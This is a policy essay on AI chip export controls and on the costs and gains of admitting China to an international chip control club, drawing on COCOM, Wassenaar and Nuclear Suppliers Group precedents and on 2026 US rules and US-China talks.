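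Companies now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. This applies to every customer, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files reports. A supplier that files reports could thus send chips to a Microsoft data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would need one to send the same chips to a Singaporean competitor.

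The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it might restrict imports from them or require new licences for chips sent to them. COCOM could not punish a lax government, and its members could seldom stop a resale from a neutral country. The new rule addresses both problems, but the United States wrote it alone. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the US Treasury and the National Security Council.

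The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run the finished models overseas. If they do, the rule will make them more dependent on the chips they can obtain at home.

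### Selling the H200

The US government let some Chinese companies buy AI chips while it was restricting what they could rent. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications individually, and it later approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

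TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the arrangement, the chips had to enter the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, before going on to China. They were probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When a government collects money on exceptions to its export controls, it is harder to dismiss the old French complaint that such controls serve commercial interests.

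In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. It let the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through in August. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

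Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval.

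The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs several times that. By Kessler's account, sales before that quarter were trivial, so they can't make up the difference. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or many of the chips are missing from the sales Kress described.

The Dutch and Japanese governments had no vote on whether the United States would license exports of the H200 chip to China. The US government was licensing chips for Chinese AI companies in the same year that Congress was drafting a law to make those two governments restrict more of their own exports.

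### What Pax Silica commits its signatories to

The closest thing to a membership list is that of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026. The Netherlands followed in June, which mattered because ASML is based there. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) notes that the Dutch dispute with Washington over equipment controls continued.

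The signatories of Pax Silica have declared in general terms that they will cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Like COCOM, Pax Silica is not a treaty, but it also has no control list or denial notifications, and signing does not commit a government to refuse any particular export.

Signing does not protect a country from American controls either. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later the United States listed it among the five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. Washington may have been right about that risk, since Singapore is a major trading hub. But a government deciding whether to join would learn from Singapore's case that signing does not guarantee easier access to chips. The hope of such access helped make Wassenaar attractive in the 1990s.

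### A deadline for allies

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put much more pressure on the allies. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, including machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its controls to their companies' machines, using the kind of authority it claims through the foreign direct product rule. An earlier version banned servicing of the restricted machines outright. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, negotiators softened this to a requirement that companies get American permission.

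The 150 days would be very short by Wassenaar's standards. If Congress passed the MATCH Act at the end of December 2026 and the period began at once, it would end around 30 May 2027.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected that the US chip curbs bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He and the prime minister promised to do everything they could to stop it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. They are complaining about both money and who decides, as COCOM's European members did for forty years.

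In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

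The MATCH Act's prospects then became less certain. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had said the act was too broad and might not go into the defence bill without changes, which could delay it until the next year. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to lobby against the act.

House Republicans published a text of the defence bill at about the same time. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported on 9 December (*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай*, 2026) that the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China and other countries of concern. Another provision would limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the number that go to users in the United States, which would still leave a good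 deal of room for trade.

### Calls for a new COCOM

Some specialists want a standing club in place of these separate measures. In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, and the researcher Emily Weinstein argued that a group of technology-producing democracies should create a new arrangement, because the existing clubs are mainly about weapons and many allied governments lack the legal power to control goods for wider strategic reasons. The EU later struggled to find a legal basis for the controls that Russia had blocked, which supports their point about legal powers.

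A new COCOM would also restrain the United States, which may make it less attractive to its American supporters. If the club decided on exceptions by consensus, the Netherlands could have objected to the H200 sales. Being able to object might persuade the Dutch to restrict more of ASML's trade, since they could be surer that American companies would not be selling to the same customers.

The main doubt is whether the governments agree enough about China, as COCOM's members broadly did about the Soviet Union. According to Lewis, even Washington's supporters would not restrict commercial trade with China in the 1990s. They are warier of China now, but it is also a far bigger customer. That helps explain the unease CSIS reported among Europeans about a new club.

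Lind and Mastanduno think in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls on China face greater obstacles than COCOM did. Their evidence suggests that one reason is that Soviet factories were bad at using the technology they obtained. Chinese companies compete in world markets and are much better at improving on what they buy. They also sell goods that COCOM's successors need, so Beijing can retaliate in a way that Moscow could not.

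These objections are strong against a broad embargo but weaker against controls on a few machines and chips, because so few countries can supply them. One government's decision is nearly enough to control extreme ultraviolet lithography, whereas COCOM needed seventeen governments.

### How far has exclusion worked?

AI chips have certainly reached China despite the controls. Faisal reported that Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Outsiders can see little of this smuggling, so estimates of its scale are imprecise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

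According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that far more restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and some of the chips in the second may have entered China legally before the rules covered them.

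Huawei also got chips from TSMC after 2020, despite the foreign direct product rule, by having another company place the orders. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the silicon pieces that do the calculating) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in this way. Huawei's main model at the time used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. By those figures, this one deception gave Huawei enough dies to match several years of its own production. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat by making it harder for chip factories to assume that a design from certain countries is harmless.

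COCOM also had trouble with front companies, and its members usually lost track of goods after delivery. Today's governments may get better tools. Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that American auditors can use to track its processors.

Even with the leaks, China is short of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has ample electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more power for the same work.

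This compares only two sites, and China could have more computing power in many smaller centres. The comparison is still better evidence than anyone had for COCOM's effect on Soviet computers, because it shows a shortage of the controlled goods. It is less clear how much of that shortage the controls caused, since China was behind in making advanced chips before 2022, and in 2026 Beijing held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted.

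That decision also affects how long exclusion can work. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and now that Beijing is protecting that demand, Washington can't easily make them dependent on American chips again by offering to sell. Under COCOM's test, a control based on a shortage was no longer justified once the target could make the item itself. Four years after the first chip rules, Chinese factories can make AI chips but not nearly enough of them, and they still can't buy the machines needed to make the best ones. The controls on those machines will probably remain useful longer than the controls on any particular chip.

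## What admitting China to an AI chip control club would gain and cost

Governments could found an AI chip control club for at least three reasons: to keep China behind, to keep AI chips from third parties such as terrorists and heavily sanctioned states, or to limit the most advanced AI development everywhere and check that nobody exceeds the limit. Admitting China would defeat the first aim. It could help keep chips from third parties, and no worldwide limit would hold for long without China. The aims also conflict, because Beijing would probably ask, in return for its help, for the same chips that governments would withhold to keep China behind.

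### Keeping China behind

The reasoning behind COCOM applies almost unchanged to this aim, because China, as a member, would help decide which Dutch chipmaking machines to withhold from its own factories.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes a club of this kind with a broader purpose. The founders would be the United States and its democratic allies, which dominate the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to prevent catastrophes, and share its benefits, especially with poorer countries. They would also restrict exports of chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not undermine these efforts. O'Keefe compares the export controls to a new COCOM, with procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A member that broke the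 rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips.

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join the club. But he writes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the scheme "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The club's main penalty is cutting off a country's chip supply, which has little effect on a country that makes its own.

China can't yet make nearly enough AI chips, so the argument supports leaving it out for now and perhaps admitting it later. But waiting would weaken the other members' bargaining position. In the 1990s Washington let COCOM close before it had Russia's promise on Iran, and then had little left to offer. China, too, will have less reason to accept conditions once it no longer needs foreign chips, which is also when its membership would be most useful to the other members.

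### Keeping chips from third parties

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides AI policy into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence applies between powerful states. If one made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage any state from trying. Nonproliferation applies to rogue actors, who might use AI to hack computer systems or create dangerous biological viruses.

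Under this division, China is a power to deter and outcompete, and rogue actors are the buyers to refuse. A club to keep chips from rogue actors could therefore include China, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union. The competitive part of the strategy would make such a club harder to run, because a government trying to stay ahead of China has its own reason to refuse it chips.

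*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whole countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan doesn't name a rival, so China, like any other country, would be admitted if its regulation met the standard and would otherwise face the restrictions.

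This is fairer than a vote on each applicant, and it gives China a reason to join even if it doesn't need foreign chips. But governments might not enforce the threatened import ban. China exports more goods than any other country, and many of its factories use AI, so enforcing the ban would be very expensive.

How much China could contribute to such a club depends on what it sells and whom it distrusts. Buyers who want large numbers of leading AI chips now need companies in the United States, Taiwan and a few other places, and the governments there can block those sales without China's help. If Huawei began exporting chips in quantity, they would need China's help, because a buyer Nvidia had turned down could go to Huawei.

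China might readily agree not to sell AI chips to terrorists and criminal hackers. It would be much less likely to refuse Russia or Pakistan. It has already stretched the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for Pakistan. So the members' common list of forbidden buyers could be very short.

### Limiting frontier AI everywhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, believes that superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement to prevent companies from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

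Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China found and lead the coalition. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit others. The proposal includes China from the start because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up, so the two would have to bring in or restrain everyone else.

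The limits apply to training, the computation that produces a model. The agreement would ban any training run of more than a trillion trillion (10^24) arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

To enforce the limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about four years to reach the banned level, so a small unmonitored set of chips would pose little danger unless researchers found much more efficient methods. To guard against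 that, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would continue, but mainly against countries outside the agreement. China would go from being the target of these controls to helping enforce them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful technology, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign it, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. Whether the agreement is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely would see the agreement as an enormous concession to China, while someone who shares the institute's view would regard the lead as not worth keeping.

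An export control club could do only part of this work, because none of the existing clubs carries out inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can require safeguards because the IAEA has inspectors to carry them out, but there is no such agency for AI chips.

### China's position and its own controls

China officially holds that export controls are legitimate but that some countries abuse them. A government white paper of December 2021 called for fair and non-discriminatory controls. That month, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution expressing concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and many of its allies voted against it. But China has joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime, so it can't consistently object to export control clubs in principle.

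China also has an extensive export control system. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear goods and lets the government retaliate against a country it believes is abusing export controls to harm China. Regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024, along with a single control list.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to a separate catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Companies could still offer foreign customers access to a model over the internet. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad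 would have simpler licensing.

The commerce ministry said the revision was partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes an analyst who called the AI listings a way to prevent proliferation. The ministry also said the revision does not target any particular country, and the founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement said nearly the same about their club.

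This is modest evidence that China could support a club against third parties. The proposal would also protect Chinese companies' technical secrets, a motive the same article discusses at greater length. The listed items include know-how for designing advanced AI chips with stacked or closely packed parts. But the catalogue covers technology rather than finished goods, so it would not by itself stop Huawei from selling chips abroad.

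China has used its controls most effectively on raw materials. It restricted some rare earths, a group of metals important for magnets and electronics, in April 2025 and widened the restrictions that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it paused the wider restrictions for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the pause until 10 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still bans sales to American military users.

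Short suspensions preserve the threat of renewed restrictions. They also make this leverage resemble Washington's chip controls, which American officials can likewise tighten or relax without anyone else's approval.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

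The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But he said the governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

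Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but the reports don't explain what these are. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The new American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent, who had promoted the dialogue, ran one of the departments that wrote the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

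The published terms of the AI dialogue contain no limits on training, no inspections, and no common policy on whom to sell chips to. The nearest precedent is the 1992 forum where COCOM's members discussed export controls with countries they had recently embargoed, without giving them a vote. But that forum came as COCOM was relaxing its embargo, while the AI dialogue began as Washington was tightening its controls.

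### What China could bring

The largest possible gain is a commitment by China not to sell Chinese-made chips to certain buyers. Other governments can't license Huawei's exports, and the foreign direct product rule is less effective against factories that no longer need American machines and software. If China kept its word, the club would cover a supplier that nobody else can control. This gain is small at present, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese customers want the ones it makes, but it would grow with Chinese production.

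China could also share information. A smuggler or a sanctioned government that failed to get chips from Nvidia's resellers might try Chinese suppliers, and Beijing could alert the other members. But members don't always report their refusals, even in clubs that don't include a rival, and Chinese officials used to be reluctant to investigate large state companies.

Admitting China might reduce its retaliation, though probably not by much. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China imposed its rare earth controls in response to American tariffs. A chip club would not change those tariffs. If the other members still refused to sell China advanced chips, its main complaint about export controls would also remain. China would have good reason to retaliate less only if admission gave it better access to chips.

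Admitting China would probably give the club more legitimacy. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Those governments have little reason to copy the controls of a club that excludes and targets their partner. O'Keefe similarly expects that any Western offer to share the benefits of AI would compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. If China joined, the club could set standards that more countries would follow. But some countries would resent the club more. France worried in 1975 that other countries would see the nuclear suppliers as a cartel, and an agreement between the two leading AI powers on who may have chips would invite the same complaint.

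### Six votes instead of five

The most obvious drawback is that China would gain a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that a club has five members who vote independently, and each accepts a proposed control 95 percent of the time. All five would agree on about 77 percent of proposals (0.95 to the fifth power). If a sixth member joined and accepted only 30 percent of proposals, all six would agree on about 23 percent (0.77 × 0.30).

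If five votes out of six are enough, a control can pass in three ways:

- all six members accept it (23 percent);
- the five original members accept it and the new one objects (54 percent);
- one original member objects and everyone else accepts it (6 percent).

Together these come to about 83 percent, slightly more than the original five managed under unanimity.

| Members and rule | Controls adopted out of 100 | Adopted over the new member's objection |
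|---|---|---|
| Five, unanimous | 77 | – |
| Six, unanimous | 23 | 0 |
| Six, five votes enough | 83 | 54 |

Under majority voting, the new member has voted against the control in 54 of the 83 cases. Export controls work through national law, so the other members can't make the new member apply controls it opposed. If it applies only the controls it voted for, it will apply 29 out of 100, compared with 23 under unanimity. Majority voting would mainly free the original members from China's veto and would do little to change what China sells.

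The veto is also less damaging than the drop from 77 to 23 suggests. If China blocked a control, the other five could adopt it in their own laws, as most Wassenaar members have done since Russia began blocking controls there. They would lose time and some consistency but could still act together.

Real votes are not independent either. Governments talk before they vote, drop proposals that have no chance, and weaken others until everyone can accept them. A club with China might therefore adopt more than 23 out of 100 proposals, but with higher thresholds and more exceptions. The example also counts every control equally. If the 30 percent that China accepts cover small military computers and the rest include the leading AI chips, the count greatly understates what the club has lost. But one control that China really enforces on Huawei could be worth more than several that only repeat what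 Washington already requires.

### Exposure, chips and the problem of leaving

China would learn a good deal from membership. Specialists would explain why a particular machine mattered and where a threshold should be. Chinese companies could then stock up before the control took effect, or design a chip just below the limit, as Nvidia did for its Chinese customers after each American rule. China would also learn from denial notifications which front companies had attracted suspicion. Inspections under a worldwide limit would reveal more, since inspectors would need ongoing access to the chips, at least at first. China would face the same risk, because American inspectors would see its data centres.

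Beijing would probably want chips in return for joining. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Russia asked for an end to COCOM's restrictions for a similar reason.

The chips and equipment China received in such a bargain could outlast its promise to refuse certain buyers. A chip works for years after delivery, and a lithography machine can make chips for even longer. A promise can end quickly, as in 2000, when Russia gave four weeks' notice that it would withdraw from its understanding on Iran. If the bargain failed, China would keep the chips and still be a member, even if the others no longer wanted it.

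If the club required consensus to expel a member, China could block its own expulsion, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A government that chose to leave would also keep everything it had learned as a member.

### Conditions before admission

The record suggests asking China for changes before admitting it. China published its nuclear export rules largely to obtain an agreement with the United States, six or seven years before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Bilateral bargaining can still produce new controls. In September 2026, the White House welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, ABC News reported.

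For AI chips, the members could ask China to add finished chips to its control list, require licenses to export them for a year or two, and tell the members which licenses it refused. That would show whether China was willing and able to enforce such controls. The members would also need to make a credible promise of admission in return. In 2002 China adopted missile export rules that closely followed those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the regime's members then rejected its bid to join, so Beijing may doubt that a second effort is worth the trouble.

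The club should list existing contracts in a written annex that all members can consult. Russia's understanding on Iran had one, but China's promise about reactors for Pakistan apparently rested on what its officials said at a confidential meeting.

If the members have to offer computing power in return, renting it out would be safer than selling chips. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer in a day, while a chip in Shenzhen is hard to recover. O'Keefe argues more generally that a country should not be able to leave the agreement and keep what it received. But a customer can train a model on rented chips and keep the model. Renting would also require Washington to relax the rule it introduced in November 2026.

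The members could also give China easier access to chips without admitting it, much as COCOM's members relaxed their rules for China in 1985. This may be the more useful precedent for governments that want China to limit its chip sales but don't want to give it a say over their own controls.

### Voting and suspension

A new club could add items to the list by five votes out of six, or a similar majority, and leave each government to decide its own licences. The founders would probably be as hard to persuade as China, because a majority could also overrule the United States or the Netherlands. The nuclear group adopted consensus as a concession to France, but American officials have valued their own veto too.

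Scher and colleagues instead keep the number of decision-makers small, so that a council of two can respond quickly. But each member can presumably block the other, so a single country could still prevent action. This may be hard to avoid, because neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits on its most important technology that other countries could change against its will.

A suspension clause is easier to write than to use. The founding text could let the other members suspend a country without counting its vote, and take away its access to denial notifications and any easier licensing. O'Keefe's plan already includes expulsion. Such a clause might discourage minor breaches, because each government would know that the others could use it. It would work against China only while China still had something to lose, and China's need for foreign chips is shrinking, which is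 also why early entry conditions are attractive.

Fixed-term membership would reverse the effect of the veto. If every country's membership lapsed after five years unless all the others renewed it, one objection would be enough to remove a member rather than protect it. But this could break up the club, because China could also vote against renewing the membership of countries such as Japan.

### Holding back information

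Members could also give China less information than they give one another. Similarly, Wassenaar's members don't have to report when they refuse a sale to Russia. A chip club could have the same rule for China.

Third countries make the separation difficult. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to sell equipment to a trader in Malaysia because it suspects the trader of supplying China. Japan needs to know this, since the trader may approach a Japanese company next, but a notice to every member would warn China that its supplier was under suspicion. The Dutch could tell Japan privately, but if most suspicious traders are buying for China, members would exchange most of their useful information in private, and the club's reports would contain little of it.

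Information about a trader who supplies North Korea or a criminal group would be safer to share, if no Chinese authority is protecting the buyer. A club with narrow aims could therefore exchange fairly complete information with China, but a club meant to stop all chip smuggling could not.

### Two clubs side by side

Governments can pursue different aims in different clubs. From 1975 the United States and its main allies sat with the Soviet Union in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while they denied it technology through COCOM. The Soviet Union therefore had a say over the conditions for selling reactors to other countries, but not over what the West sold it. The founders of Wassenaar gave up this separation when they put arms and dual-use goods in one club and admitted Russia to both parts.

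Today's equivalent would be an inner group that withholds the best chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and a wider group in which China helps keep chips from agreed third parties. US rules and the matching Dutch and Japanese controls already form a loose version of the inner group. The wider group doesn't exist, but the two governments could discuss it in the US-China dialogue if both wanted to.

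This two-tier design seems best for a government that wants to keep China behind and also keep chips from third parties. China would sit in the wider group but have no vote on the inner group's controls, and its officials would not see the inner group's denial notifications. The members could start with a short list of forbidden buyers and a warning system, so they would risk little if China later stopped cooperating.

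China might refuse to help police the trade in chips that it can't buy itself. The Soviet Union accepted a similar position over nuclear goods, but it had its own nuclear industry and a strong interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. China wants foreign AI chips more than the Soviet Union wanted Western reactors, and so far has shown less concern about who else has them. Still, China remains in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while facing American chip controls, so it is willing to cooperate in one field while being restricted in another.

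The two-club design is much less suited to a worldwide limit on AI development. Under such a limit, China would be asked to open its data centres to inspection while other countries still refused it chips. The United States would hold many more chips even if both sides kept to the limit, so it could resume training with a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. China would therefore have good reason to demand an end to the chip controls before signing, and the United States would have equally good reason to keep them in case China cheated. Drafters would have to settle that conflict first, which a voting rule would not help them do.
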